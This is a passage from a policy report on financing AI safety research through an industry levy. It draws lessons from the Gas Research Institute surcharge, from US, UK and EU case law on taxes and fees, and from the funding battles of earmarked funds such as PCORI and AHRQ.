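The proposal would have closed the two biggest gaps, resignation and discounting. It could not have covered oil suppliers or intrastate pipelines, though a smaller surcharge would have reduced their advantage.

One commissioner, Donald Santa, supported opening the discussion but called the charge a "tax" and asked whether it was still justified. FERC had backed GRI during a gas shortage, when the government controlled prices, but the shortage and most of the controls had since ended. Santa pointed out that the Electric Power Research Institute, the electricity industry's equivalent, had never had such a surcharge. This was a fair challenge, but most electricity companies still had local monopolies and could recover their contributions more easily than a pipeline could.

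### The settlement and the failed attempt to reopen it

Opposition to a permanent charge led to negotiations. GRI itself had endorsed a pipeline industry plan to make all its funding voluntary from 2003. In April 1998 FERC approved a compromise that would end the surcharge by 31 December 2004. Oil & Gas Journal's *FERC OKs new GRI funding agreement* (1998) lists planned collections of $164 million in 1998, $132 million in 1999 and $98 million in 2000. After that the surcharge would pay only for core research, capped at $70 million in 2001 and $60 million a year from 2002 to 2004. Pipelines could still discount the surcharge.

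Most of the industry supported the deal, including pipelines, producers and consumer groups. Some distribution companies on the East Coast objected that their customers would pay the full surcharge while customers elsewhere got discounts.

In 2000 GRI combined with the Institute of Gas Technology, a research laboratory, to form the Gas Technology Institute (GTI). In 2004, with the surcharge about to expire, GTI asked FERC for a new one of 0.56 cents per unit. It expected to raise $48 million a year for five years by charging for 8.3 trillion cubic feet of gas a year, carried by pipelines that supported its application. The 1992 surcharge had in effect covered much more gas, about 13.2 trillion cubic feet.

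According to *GTI debates* (Lorenzetti, 2004), the American Gas Association and the US Department of Transportation backed GTI. Opponents included gas producers, industrial customers, the Missouri regulator and an association of state consumer advocates. The Fertilizer Institute, whose members use a lot of gas, said that GRI had collected $688 million in return for a promise to ask for nothing more, and that GTI should return the money if it wanted to break that promise. GTI replied that it was a separate organisation and had never signed the settlement.

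FERC rejected the application in November 2004. Its *Order on Application for Advance Approval of a Research and Development Program* (2004) found that GTI had taken over GRI's staff, members and surcharge income, and so had to keep its promise. FERC also said that compulsory funding was unnecessary because GTI was already raising about $42 million a year from other sources, and any pipeline could ask to recover reasonable research costs through its own rates.

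This was a striking change from 1997, when FERC had seen little evidence that the industry would pay voluntarily for enough research. The $42 million was only about a fifth of GRI's peak income. FERC also cited a "consensus in opposition" among the industry and its customers, but many distribution companies had supported GTI. Still, FERC's legal reason would probably have been enough on its own, since companies had paid the surcharge for seven years on the understanding that it would end.

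### What happened to the research

GTI turned to state regulators, who control what local distribution companies can charge. *Direct Testimony of Ronald Edelstein* (Edelstein, 2006), given to the Missouri regulator, reports that 21 states had authorised research funding for at least one company, although the list names New York twice. GTI asked for 1.74 cents per unit. Each company would choose its own projects from GTI's list and could give the money to another research organisation instead.

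Ten of the 14 projects planned for the company in the Missouri case would help it run its network, for example by finding leaks or locating buried plastic pipes. Safer and cheaper repairs help customers, but they also benefit the company directly. Edelstein, who worked for GTI, said that four projects suited to low-income households, including a cheaper high-efficiency water heater, would not go ahead without new money from state surcharges.

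MIT's 2011 study *The Future of Natural Gas* found that federal spending had not replaced the lost surcharge, and that gas research was narrower and well below its peak. In 2005 Congress had created a fund from oil and gas royalties, but it covered only exploration and production. Including that fund, the Department of Energy spent $67.8 million on gas technology in 2010, about a third of GRI's peak income even before adjusting for inflation. Large oil companies had begun to do more research on shale gas, but according to the study they were still likely to neglect work with slow or uncertain returns.

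### How much GRI's research was worth

GRI regularly paid for estimates of its own benefits. The most detailed, *Benefits of GRI R&D Results That Have Been Placed in Commercial Use* (Bournakis and Pine, 2001), examined 116 products that reached the market between 1996 and 2000. For each product, Bournakis and Pine compared its costs to a typical user with those of the product the user would otherwise have bought. They added up the savings over the product's life, discounted at 5% a year above inflation, and multiplied the total by the sales that vendors expected.

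The benefits totaled about $7.9 billion. GRI had spent $726.8 million over the five years, or $842 million after adjusting for interest and inflation, so the benefit was $9.40 for every dollar spent, with a range of $7.30 to $13. A later estimate for 1999 to 2003, made with the same method and attached to Edelstein's testimony, was $8 per dollar.

These figures are probably too high. Pine worked for GRI, and vendors have reason to be optimistic about their own sales. The calculation also leaves out money that GRI's industrial partners put into the projects. It compares products launched in 1996–2000 with spending in the same years, although much of the work on them must have been done earlier, when budgets were larger. If the products had cost $200 million a year for five years, the return would fall to just under $8 per dollar. However, Bournakis and Pine counted all of GRI's spending but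 left out 54 products that were less successful or harder to value. The programme would have lost money only if their estimate was more than nine times too high.

An earlier paper, *How the Gas Research Institute (GRI) Helped Transform the US Natural Gas Industry* (Burnett, Monetta and Silverman, 1993), put the benefits since 1978 at between $11 billion and $132 billion. The wide range shows how much the estimate depends on its assumptions.

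The biggest benefit may have come from research on gas trapped in coal and shale, which most companies once thought was too hard to extract. Production from coal seams rose from under 50 billion cubic feet a year in the 1980s to more than 1,600 billion by 2003. MIT credits this growth to the combination of GRI's tests and demonstrations of the technology, earlier studies paid for by the Department of Energy, and a tax credit that Congress gave producers. It also says the research helped lay the foundation for shale gas, which boomed only after the surcharge had ended.

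### A hidden charge or a lost public good

Consumer advocates had good reasons to welcome the end of the surcharge. Households had little say in how GRI spent the money, and those without a choice of supplier paid more than their share so that large customers could get discounts. Producers and appliance makers gained from research they paid little or nothing for. The American Gas Association cited gas's 67% share of heating in new homes as proof of GRI's success, but that share was less obviously good for families who already heated with gas than it was for gas companies.

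GRI's research was arguably a lost public good, because no company could capture most of the benefit of safer furnaces or cleaner production, and so none replaced the money. MIT's figures support this, at least for total spending. Abolishing the surcharge saved a household less than $2 a year at the 1992 rate, and GRI's research would have paid for itself even if its true return were a small fraction of the estimates.

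Both views are partly right, because GRI did two kinds of research. It would have been reasonable to leave the development of commercial chillers and restaurant fryers to companies. The case for compulsory funding was much stronger for basic science and for research on safety and the environment. FERC's 1997 plan would have separated the two kinds, and it was probably better than either the old surcharge or the voluntary system that followed.

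### What made the levy fragile

GRI's history suggests five things to check before relying on a levy in another industry.

| Weakness | What happened in the gas industry | What to check elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Payers can leave | Pipelines could resign from GRI | Does the law bind every firm, or only members of a scheme? |
| Competitors are exempt | Oil suppliers and pipelines within one state paid nothing | How much of the market could customers buy from sellers outside the levy? |
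| Payers cannot pass the cost on | Pipelines had to discount but still owed GRI the full amount | How often do firms sell below their list prices, and how large is the levy compared with their margins? |
| One firm's exit raises the others' bills | GRI divided a fixed budget among its remaining members | Does the law fix the rate or the total to be raised? |
| A negotiated deal can end the levy | FERC approved the settlement without a vote in Congress | Who can abolish the levy, and do the payers have to agree to keep it? |

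The British gambling levy avoids several of these problems, because operators must pay it to keep their licences, and one operator's departure does not raise anyone else's bill. Unlicensed foreign websites still escape the levy, as the Texas pipelines did and as a foreign AI developer might. The American health insurer fee is harder to avoid, because an employer that drops its insurer and pays its workers' medical bills itself still owes the fee.

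Under a fixed rate, however, researchers lose funding when firms leave, while the remaining firms pay no more than before. If customers can easily switch to exempt competitors, the levy may also cost a firm more in lost sales than in payments.

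## What the law allows

A developer could challenge an American research levy in court by arguing that it is a tax imposed without legal authority, that it forces the company to pay for speech it disagrees with, or that Congress gave too much power to an agency or a private body. No court has ruled on a research levy on AI companies, so the best guide is how judges have treated charges on farmers, telephone companies and others.

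### Taxes and fees

Broadly, a fee pays for something the payer receives or for the cost of regulating the payer, while a tax raises money to benefit the public. In 1992 Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge, described the classic form of each. A legislature imposes the classic tax on many people and spends the money on the whole community. A regulator charges the classic fee to the companies it regulates and puts the money in a special fund to cover its costs.

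A research levy on frontier developers would have features of both a fee and a tax. As with a fee, only a few companies would pay, and the money would go into a special fund. But the research would mainly protect the public, and judges often give the most weight to how the government uses the money. A court would therefore probably call the levy a tax.

A federal agency cannot tax anyone unless Congress lets it. In the early 1970s the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) charged cable television companies 30 cents per subscriber per year, relying on an old law that let agencies collect fees. The Supreme Court ruled in 1974 that this law allowed fees only for the value a company itself received, not for benefits to the public. The Commerce Department would have the same problem if it tried to create a research levy under its general powers.

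Congress can impose a tax, but the Constitution sets some conditions. Bills for raising revenue must start in the House of Representatives, excise taxes must apply uniformly across the country, and Congress may not tax exports. In 1998 the Supreme Court stopped the government from collecting a harbour charge on exports. The charge was 0.125% of the value of the cargo, which did not closely reflect how much a ship used the harbour, so the Court held that it was a tax and not a fee. A levy of 1% of an AI company's revenue would be a tax for the same reason, so the government could not collect it on exports. It is unclear whether selling a French customer access to a model counts as an export, but Congress could avoid the question by exempting foreign sales.

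Labeling the levy a tax would also help researchers. A company that objects to a federal tax must generally pay first and then sue for a refund, so the fund would keep receiving money during the lawsuit.

The distinction is hard to apply even to familiar charges. In *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), Supreme Court Justice Elena Kagan called it "a morass" and gave the example of the premiums banks pay for deposit insurance. The insurance helps banks attract customers, but it also protects depositors and everyone else who benefits from a stable banking system.

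### Three rulings on farm advertising

The Supreme Court has held that the First Amendment sometimes protects people from having to pay for somebody else's speech. It applied this idea to American farm levies three times in eight years. All three cases concerned advertising, and the Court did not decide whether a levy payer can refuse to fund research.

*Glickman v. Wileman Brothers & Elliott* (1997) was about California nectarines, plums and peaches. Federal marketing orders set standards for the size and ripeness of the fruit and exempted the industry from antitrust law. They also made companies fund advertising for California fruit in general. Wileman, a large producer, stopped paying in 1987 after a dispute over the ripeness and size rules, and challenged the advertising the following year.

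Wileman lost five to four. In the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, Justice John Paul Stevens pointed out that producers could still say whatever they liked, that nobody had to speak, and that the advertisements expressed no political or ideological views. The advertising was also "germane" to the marketing orders, meaning it served the purpose for which the government had made the producers cooperate. Stevens therefore treated the charge as ordinary economic regulation.

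Four years later, in *United States v. United Foods* (2001), the Court ruled six to three against a levy on mushrooms. A Tennessee company had objected to paying up to one cent a pound, mostly for advertisements that promoted all mushrooms, because it wanted customers to believe its own were better. According to the opinion on FindLaw, Justice Anthony Kennedy distinguished the fruit case because mushroom growers competed freely and the government ran no wider regulatory scheme. The levy existed almost entirely to pay for speech, and even a minor disagreement about that speech was enough for a First Amendment claim.

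Breyer, by then on the Supreme Court, dissented. He found it odd that a constitution meant to protect freedom would allow compulsory advertising only where the government also restricted competition. He also cited the industry's experience that voluntary campaigns were unreliable and unfair, which is the free-riding argument for a levy. Breyer seems right that the majority's rule rewards heavier regulation, but lawyers drafting an AI levy would still have to follow it.

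The mushroom ruling put other farm levies at risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Farm Product "Check-off" Programs* reports that appeals courts later found the beef, pork and dairy programmes unconstitutional. The beef case reached the Supreme Court as *Johanns v. Livestock Marketing Association* (2005). Ranchers who had to pay $1 per animal complained that generic beef advertising made it harder to sell American or grain-fed beef as superior.

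This time the government won, by arguing that the advertisements were its own speech. Congress had set the basic message, the Secretary of Agriculture could dismiss the people who designed the campaigns, and officials approved every word. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that taxpayers constantly pay for government messages they dislike, and that it makes no difference whether the money comes from general taxes or a levy on one industry. Three justices dissented because they thought a government using a targeted levy this way should at least have to identify itself as the speaker.

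### Research that criticises the payers

If a levy paid for a university study which concluded that a developer should never have released its best-selling model, the developer could argue that the law had made it pay for a private opinion it rejects. The beef ruling is the government's most obvious defence, but it fits this case badly. The Court relied on officials' control of the message, and an arm's-length fund exists partly to stop officials from controlling what researchers publish. Greater independence therefore makes the research harder to defend as the government's own speech.

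The government could also point out that agencies give out billions of dollars in research grants without approving the wording of each paper, and that nobody may withhold taxes because of what those papers conclude. If a targeted levy is no different from a general tax, as Scalia reasoned, AI companies should not be able to withhold a levy on those grounds either. But Scalia was writing about speech that the government controlled, so a court could limit his reasoning to such cases.

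Congress could also make the levy part of a wider safety law, with registration, testing and incident reports. The research would then be germane to a regulatory scheme, as the fruit advertising was. This defence has been weaker since 2018, when the Supreme Court decided *Janus v. AFSCME*, a case about government employees who had to pay union fees. The Court overruled an earlier union case that it had discussed at length in the fruit and mushroom rulings, and said that a compulsory payment of this kind must at least serve a compelling public interest that the government could not achieve with much less interference. Preventing mass deaths is clearly a compelling interest, but a developer would reply that ordinary taxes could pay for the same research.

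The way the fund chooses projects would also matter. Students at the University of Wisconsin objected to a compulsory fee that supported student groups they disagreed with. In 2000 the Supreme Court allowed such fees if the university distributed the money without favouring any viewpoint. An AI fund would have a similar argument if it chose studies by peer review, but not if it supported only researchers who wanted to halt AI development.

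A levy for research should be easier to defend than one for advertising, because nobody knows what a study will find when the company pays the levy. The legal risk would rise if the fund campaigned for stricter laws. The fund should also avoid publishing reports in the name of "America's AI developers", because the beef ruling left open a separate claim by payers if the public would think the message was theirs.

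No court appears to have stopped the American fee on health insurance on free-speech grounds in more than a decade. This offers only limited reassurance, because those who pay the fee have little reason to sue: it is a few dollars a person, and the studies it funds mostly test other companies' products.

Developers might also argue that the levy is a special tax on speakers. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on newspapers' ink and paper. The first $100,000 of ink and paper each year was exempt, so only a few large publishers paid. The Court feared that a government could use such a tax to punish its critics. An AI levy with a high revenue threshold would also fall on very few companies.

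This argument works only if courts decide that an AI model's output is speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to say so at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, and the question remains open. A levy on the computing power used in training would probably withstand this argument better than a levy on chatbot subscriptions, because computing power is easier to link to a model's danger than to what the model tells people.

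### Who may set the rate

Congress might want an agency to adjust the levy as the cost of research changes. The Supreme Court's 2025 ruling on telephone charges makes this easier. Telephone companies must pay into a fund that subsidises communications for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Each quarter the FCC sets the rate by dividing the expected cost of the subsidies by the companies' expected revenue. If the subsidies cost $2 billion and the revenue is $8 billion, the rate is 25%, and a company with $100 million of revenue owes $25 million. The actual rate in early 2022 was 25.2%.

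Consumers' Research, an advocacy group, argued that these contributions were taxes and that Congress had to set a rate or a maximum. It lost 6–3. Kagan applied the usual test for delegated powers, which requires Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. She held that the test is the same for taxes and fees. The law required the FCC to collect an amount "sufficient" for the subsidies, which she read as no less than they needed and no more.

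Congress had also named the groups to help and restricted the subsidies to services that were essential, affordable and already common. If the FCC could have subsidised anything it liked, the limit would have meant little. Kagan thought these restrictions mattered more than a numerical cap. A law that let the FCC collect up to $5 trillion would have passed the challengers' test but would not have restrained the agency.

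An AI levy could copy this approach if Congress described the research carefully. For example, Congress could authorise an agency to collect enough money to study whether frontier models can escape human control or help people build biological weapons or attack computer networks, and how to prevent this. A judge could compare the agency's spending with that description. An instruction to fund "beneficial AI research" would be much riskier because it would be harder to check spending against.

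The three dissenters wanted stricter limits on delegated taxes, so a cautious drafter would add a maximum rate as well. Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined the majority but wrote separately that giving such powers to agencies independent of the President raises "substantial questions". Giving them to a department whose head the President can dismiss would be safer, but it would also expose the levy to more political pressure.

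### Whether a nonprofit may spend the money

A private nonprofit company manages the telephone fund and makes the forecasts used to set the rate. Consumers' Research objected to the company's role too. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. But in 1940 it upheld a revised scheme in which boards of coal companies proposed prices and a government agency decided whether to accept them.

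The telephone fund resembles the 1940 scheme. The FCC appoints the nonprofit's board, approves its budget and reviews its forecasts before setting the rate. The nonprofit may not make policy, and anyone it treats unfairly can appeal to the FCC. The challengers said the FCC rubber-stamped the forecasts, but the majority thought it was enough that the forecasts had no effect without the agency's approval.

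Under these rulings, a committee of AI developers could suggest a levy rate to an agency but could not decide what its rivals owed. A nonprofit that chooses research projects should be able to act more freely than the telephone nonprofit, because it isn't regulating anyone when it gives a grant to one university and refuses another. But the Court didn't decide this point. The closest example is PCORI, the medical research institute, where Congress set the formula for the insurance fee and the institute's board chooses the studies.

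Government appointments to the board could also invite a legal challenge. In 1995 the Supreme Court treated Amtrak, the passenger railway, as part of the government for constitutional purposes, although Congress had declared that it was not. If a court did the same to an AI fund, developers could argue that the wrong official had appointed its directors. The Comptroller General appoints most of PCORI's board, and that method may be vulnerable to such a challenge because the Comptroller General heads an office that works for Congress.

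A fund can be lawful without a new vote from Congress every year. In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's standing funding, holding that an appropriation only has to identify a source of public money and the purposes for which an agency may spend it.

### State levies and federal attempts to override them

States can currently impose a levy on AI developers because Congress has not prohibited it. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. The law firm DWT's article *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* lists the likely arguments: that differing state rules burden interstate commerce, that disclosure requirements compel speech, or that federal law takes priority. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the government would have to persuade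 a court. Most of these arguments target rules for developers and would be harder to use against a simple levy.

Congress could restrict state levies much further. In June 2026 Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a draft bill (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026) that would have stopped states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). A state charge on each training run would probably count as such a law, while a tax on the profits of all companies would not. A levy on sales of AI services within the state might or might not count. If a federal law blocked New York's safety law, it would probably also block the state's charge for oversight, because the charge pays only for administering that law.

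In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft would also have overridden state AI laws. But the next day, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported no consensus in Congress. In December, Smith expected differing state laws to survive the midterm elections but thought the new Congress might produce a federal standard (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026). A state that passes a levy in 2027 could therefore lose it within a year or two.

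Even without an override, a state may tax only its fair share of a company's interstate business. Suppose a developer has $10 billion of revenue worldwide and makes 8% of its sales in New York. A 1% levy on its New York revenue would be $8 million. A 1% levy on its worldwide revenue would be $100 million, and if all fifty states did the same, they would take half the company's revenue. The federal Internet Tax Freedom Act also forbids states from taxing online commerce in ways they don't tax similar offline commerce. Maryland has spent years in court defending its 2021 tax on digital advertising, partly because of this law.

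State constitutions add their own rules. California once charged paint makers and other companies responsible for lead pollution to fund a programme that tested and helped children exposed to lead. In 1997 the state's supreme court held that the charge was a fee, because the companies were paying for harm their products had caused, and that a simple majority of the legislature could impose it. Since voters changed the rule in 2010, most compulsory state charges in California have counted as taxes, which need a two-thirds vote in both houses. The state must prove that any exception applies, such as the one for the reasonable cost of licensing and inspections. An AI research levy looks much more like the lead charge than a licensing charge, so it would probably need a two-thirds vote.

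More than a dozen states require a supermajority for at least some tax increases. New York does not, but its courts can strike down a fee that greatly exceeds the cost of regulation. The state's AI office therefore couldn't turn the oversight charge into a research levy without a new law.

### Statutory authority in the UK

The Bill of Rights of 1689 forbids the government to raise money without Parliament's consent, and courts have applied this strictly. After the First World War, the official in charge of food supplies charged a dairy company twopence a gallon for a licence to buy milk. The courts held the charge unlawful because no Act clearly authorised it, even though the company had agreed to pay. British ministers likewise could not make developers pay for research as a condition of releasing a model unless Parliament had given them that power.

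Parliament has often given ministers the power to impose levies on industry. The Industrial Organisation and Development Act 1947 let them charge an industry for scientific research, and they used it to charge cutlery makers and iron founders, among others. The gambling levy rests on a similar power in the Gambling Act. A new Act would be the clearest way to impose a levy on AI developers. British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, so developers would have much less chance of defeating the levy in court than in the United States.

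The Treasury may be a bigger obstacle. Its handbook, *Managing Public Money*, generally limits a fee to the cost of the service. Taxes normally go into the government's main account, and the Treasury has long disliked earmarking them for particular uses. It does make exceptions, as it did for the gambling levy, but it kept the right to approve how that money is spent. It would probably want the same control over an AI levy.

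### Who could impose a levy in the EU

The European Union has no general power to tax. Its member states can agree on common taxes, but the main treaty provisions require every government's consent, so a single country that hosts an AI company could block a levy. The EU's budget rules also generally pool revenue, so reserving a levy for research would need a specific exception.

A supervision fee is easier to create, because the EU can usually do so through a law that passes by a qualified majority of governments. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission charges very large online platforms for the cost of supervising them, up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income. In 2025 an EU court annulled the first fees for Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set out its method in the wrong type of legal act, but it let the fees stand temporarily while the Commission corrected the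 mistake. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, included fines for developers but no comparable fee.

The European Coal and Steel Community charged coal and steel producers a levy for more than forty years and spent part of the money on research for their industries. Its founding treaty, which expired in 2002, gave it the power to impose levies, but nothing similar exists for AI.

A country could impose a levy on its own. In 2020 the EU's highest court upheld Hungarian taxes on turnover that fell mostly on foreign-owned companies. The rates rose with turnover, and the court accepted this as a reasonable way to measure ability to pay. France or Germany could use the same reasoning to defend a levy on the largest AI developers, who would probably complain that it fell mainly on foreign companies.

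### Which designs look safest

The safest American design would be a federal tax under a law that sets the rate and clearly describes the research, with an existing science agency awarding the money after peer review. Each part has close precedents, but politicians would have more influence over the agency than over a separate fund. A nonprofit like PCORI would be more independent but carry somewhat more legal risk, mainly over how its board is appointed. A levy that an agency created without new legislation, or one whose rate the developers set for one another, would probably fail. States could impose levies on local sales, but Congress could override them.

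No court has decided whether a company can be required to pay for independent research whose authors call the company's product dangerous, or whether a levy on a few AI developers is a tax on speech. In case the government loses on the first question, Congress could write the law so that if a court blocked the grants to outside researchers, the money would go to the government's own testing of AI models. The published results of that testing would be much easier to defend as government speech.

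## Whether earmarked funds survive later governments

Even if a research levy survives a legal challenge, the legislature can later repeal the earmark, and a government that dislikes the research can often stop it without repealing anything. Supporters say a levy with its own trust fund is still safer from a change of government than a programme that needs a new appropriation every year, and the historical record gives some support for this.

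### Five ways to lose an earmark

From 1980, American oil and chemical companies paid taxes into the Superfund, a trust fund for cleaning up polluted land. The taxes expired at the end of 1995, and Congress did not renew them. By 2003 the fund had spent its saved tax money. General taxation then covered most of the programme's budget until the industry taxes returned in stages in 2022 and 2023.

A legislature can also cancel a fund before its sunset or divert the money. In 2005 the US Congress created a research fund for oil and gas production that was due to receive $50 million a year from royalties until 2017 without a yearly vote. Congress repealed it in a budget deal in December 2013. In California, voters approved a cigarette tax in 1988 and reserved 5% of it for research on diseases linked to smoking. In the mid-1990s state legislators moved some of the money for research and anti-smoking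 education into medical care, which suited the tobacco companies. Anti-smoking groups sued, and the courts ruled that the legislators could not override the voters' decision.

Sometimes the fund survives but a later government spreads it over more causes. Britain's National Lottery began in 1994 with five good causes: the arts, sport, heritage, charities and projects to mark the millennium. In 1998 a new government added health, education and the environment, which taxes had mostly paid for. The original five causes then got a smaller share.

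Inflation can erode the value of a levy set as a fixed sum. The American federal petrol tax, which mainly pays for roads, has been 18.4 cents a gallon since 1993 and has lost more than half its value. Since 2008 Congress has added more than $250 billion from the general budget to keep the road fund solvent. A fixed charge for each AI training run would have the same problem, which a levy set as a percentage of revenue would avoid.

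Finally, the executive may leave the money unspent. From 1983 the owners of American nuclear power stations paid a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour towards a permanent store for their waste. The Obama administration abandoned the chosen site, Yucca Mountain, and the nuclear regulator stopped its review of the site, although it still had about $11 million to spend on it. In 2013 a court ordered the regulator to resume the review. After a separate ruling, the government stopped collecting the fee in 2014. The fund then held roughly $30 billion, and the country still has no permanent store.

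Inflation and unspent money are especially hard to fight, because nobody has to vote for them.

### PCORI's renewal in 2019

The trust fund that supports PCORI, the medical research institute, reached its expiry date on 30 September 2019 before Congress had agreed to renew it. Two stopgap laws let the fund keep spending until 20 December (Sarata 2020, *Funding for ACA-Established Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Trust Fund (PCORTF) Extended Through FY2029*). A spending law then extended both the fund and the insurance fee to 2029.

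PCORI had plenty of organised support by then. According to Sarata, the fund distributed about $4 billion between 2012 and 2019, including about $3.2 billion to PCORI. Much of this went to universities and hospitals around the country. Research institutions, patient groups and medical societies lobbied through a coalition called Friends of PCORI Reauthorization. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Bill Cassidy, a Republican, backed a ten-year extension.

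The extension was less welcome to the companies that paid the fee. Many employers had expected their 2019 payment to be the last, and the IRS temporarily relaxed its rules on counting insured people because some employers might not have kept the figures. But the spending law that extended the fee also repealed three much larger health taxes, including a separate fee that cost insurers around $15 billion a year, so few companies would have opposed the whole law over a few dollars per person.

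Congress also used the deadline to change the programme. It altered PCORI's funding and board, and told the institute to prioritise research on maternal deaths and on intellectual and developmental disabilities. A sunset clause makes such changes easier, but the approaching deadline had also made PCORI wary of long studies.

### The attempt to cancel PCORI's money in 2026

On 9 June 2026 the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 28 for a bill that would take away a year of PCORI's funding. The vote followed party lines (O'Toole and Prest, *AAMC, NIH Coalition Issue Statements on House FY27 HHS Spending Bill*). Section 530 of the bill provides that "amounts made available for fiscal year 2027" to PCORI's trust fund "are hereby permanently rescinded" (U.S. House of Representatives, *Department of Labor Appropriations Act, 2027*, 2026). House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Amid Cost-of-Living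 Crisis, House Republicans Jeopardize Health Care Coverage* (2026) puts the loss at nearly $1 billion.

The bill's wording covers only PCORI's 2027 money. PCORI would keep what it had already received and would still be due payments in 2028 and 2029. It could probably survive the year by making few new awards, unless Congress repeated the cut. Some descriptions made the cut sound broader. BenefitsPRO, a trade publication, reported that the bill would take any cash in the fund, and AcademyHealth, an association of health services researchers, said it would eliminate PCORI.

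The section doesn't mention the fee on health insurance, so insurers and employers would presumably have to keep paying it, but the Treasury would keep the proceeds. If the fee supplies about three-fifths of the fund, nearly $600 million collected for medical research that year would become general revenue.

The committee's reasons for targeting PCORI are not entirely clear. Representative Madeleine Dean, a Democrat who opposed the cut, said she understood that Republicans thought PCORI duplicated research by other federal agencies. Budget rules may also have mattered, because appropriators who cancel automatic spending can generally count the saving towards the cost of other programmes in the same bill.

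The next section of the bill would cancel $1.9 billion raised from another charge on insurers, which pays for the government's health insurance website, HealthCare.gov. Robert Aderholt, the bill's Republican sponsor, told the committee that this "prevents unnecessary accumulation of unused balances". Representative Steny Hoyer, a Democrat, called it squandering money the government had already collected. An AI research fund that saves in good years could face the same argument as Aderholt's, since a large balance gives legislators a reason to cut and more money to take.

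Neither cancellation has become law. In June, ACTS's *News from the Hill* (2026) described the bill's chances in the full House as uncertain because of the party-line vote. BenefitsPRO noted that the Senate usually removes cuts to health programmes from House spending bills. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed its own version. AcademyHealth broadly welcomed it and, in *Senate Appropriations Bill Supports AHRQ and USPSTF* (2026), reported no cut to PCORI, so the Senate text probably leaves the trust fund intact.

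The government is running on a stopgap law that expires on 11 December. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026) would extend stopgap funding to 19 March 2027. If it passes, the next Congress, which Democrats will control, will settle the health budget. PCORI's 2027 money therefore looks fairly safe, but the institute needs another renewal before its fund expires in September 2029.

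### A research agency with a yearly budget

AHRQ, the agency that is supposed to publicise PCORI's findings, also pays for its own research on subjects such as patient safety. It gets most of its money from yearly appropriations.

Congress gave the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) $345 million for the 2026 financial year. In *Trump Has Quietly Throttled an Agency*, Allen (2026) found from federal records that AHRQ had spent less than $15 million on grants by late July. It had issued no new grant for more than a year. About three-quarters of its staff, including all its grant managers, had left or lost their jobs since January 2025. On 15 July, it told researchers that it was halting at least 104 grants.

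The $15 million looks somewhat smaller than it is, because AHRQ's budget also pays for salaries, contracts and a large national survey of medical spending, and two months of the financial year remained. But by September AHRQ had cancelled more than 150 grants, and senators were asking about agreements that had moved its money to other agencies and purposes, according to AcademyHealth's *AHRQ Funding Questions, Preventive Care, and the Evidence Needed* (2026). Late in October it was still unclear how much of the appropriation was paying for health services research, according to AcademyHealth's *Unanswered Questions Remain About AHRQ Funding and Grantmaking* (2026).

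The administration also cancelled some of the money outright. A president can ask Congress to cancel funds and may hold them for 45 days while Congress decides. In a pocket rescission, the financial year ends in that time, so funds valid only for that year can lapse without Congress's agreement. Roll Call's *White House cancels health, education funds approved by Congress* (2026) reports that the administration announced a pocket rescission of $810 million on 25 September 2026, five days before the year ended. *Proposed AHRQ Cut Raises Questions About Infection Prevention Research and Support* (Martonicz, 2026) puts AHRQ's share at $27.7 million.

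Senior appropriators from both parties called the move illegal. But the administration had cancelled about $4 billion of foreign aid in the same way in 2025, and the Supreme Court sided with it. PCORI's money is harder to cancel this way because it does not lapse every September. The danger would be greater in 2029, when the trust fund is due to end.

In *Department of Health and Human Services*, a legal decision issued on 7 October 2026, the congressional auditor GAO found that the health department had broken the Impoundment Control Act, the 1974 law that limits a president's power to withhold funds. The department had dismissed the people who ran AHRQ's grants and then left the agency's 2025 money unspent without telling Congress. The decision came a week after the 2025–26 financial year ended, and GAO noted that lawsuits over the money were still under way.

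Congress is divided over AHRQ's funding for 2027. COSSA's *FY 2027 House LHHS Appropriations Analysis* (2026) shows that the president requested $240 million and the House bill provided nothing. The House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education Appropriations Act* (2026) called the agency "duplicative". The Senate committee proposed about $330 million, along with instructions to keep enough staff and maintain a working grant programme. AcademyHealth noted that many of these instructions are not binding.

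### What AHRQ's troubles say about levies

PCORI and AHRQ do similar research under the same president and the same Congress, but they differ in more than their source of money.

| | PCORI | AHRQ |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Private nonprofit | Agency of the health department |
| Main funding | Standing appropriation until 2029 | Yearly appropriation |
| Share of the insurance-fee trust fund | 80% | 16% |
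| Who controls the staff | Its own board and managers | The health secretary |
| House committee's plan for 2027 | Cancel the year's trust fund money | End the yearly appropriation |

AHRQ's experience is good evidence that a yearly appropriation does not guarantee research, but it is weaker evidence for funding research through a levy instead. Congress funded AHRQ in 2026, but the money did not reach researchers because the executive had removed the people who awarded it. The executive could have done the same if all the money had come from industry.

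AHRQ itself receives levy money, and how it spent that money would be a better test of whether earmarking protects funds. Its 16% share of a trust fund worth nearly $1 billion would be up to $160 million a year. If AHRQ spent the levy money normally while its yearly appropriation went unused, the earmark probably helped. If both went unspent, the important difference between AHRQ and PCORI is who employs the staff. The published accounts of AHRQ's troubles do not separate the levy money from the appropriation.

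About two-fifths of PCORI's fund comes from the Treasury rather than the levy, and the 2019 law protects both sources in the same way. A nonprofit with a ten-year appropriation from ordinary taxes might have been just as secure. The levy may help politically, since PCORI's supporters can say that health plans pay for much of the research, but 34 members of the House committee voted to cancel the money.

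### The gambling levy's review

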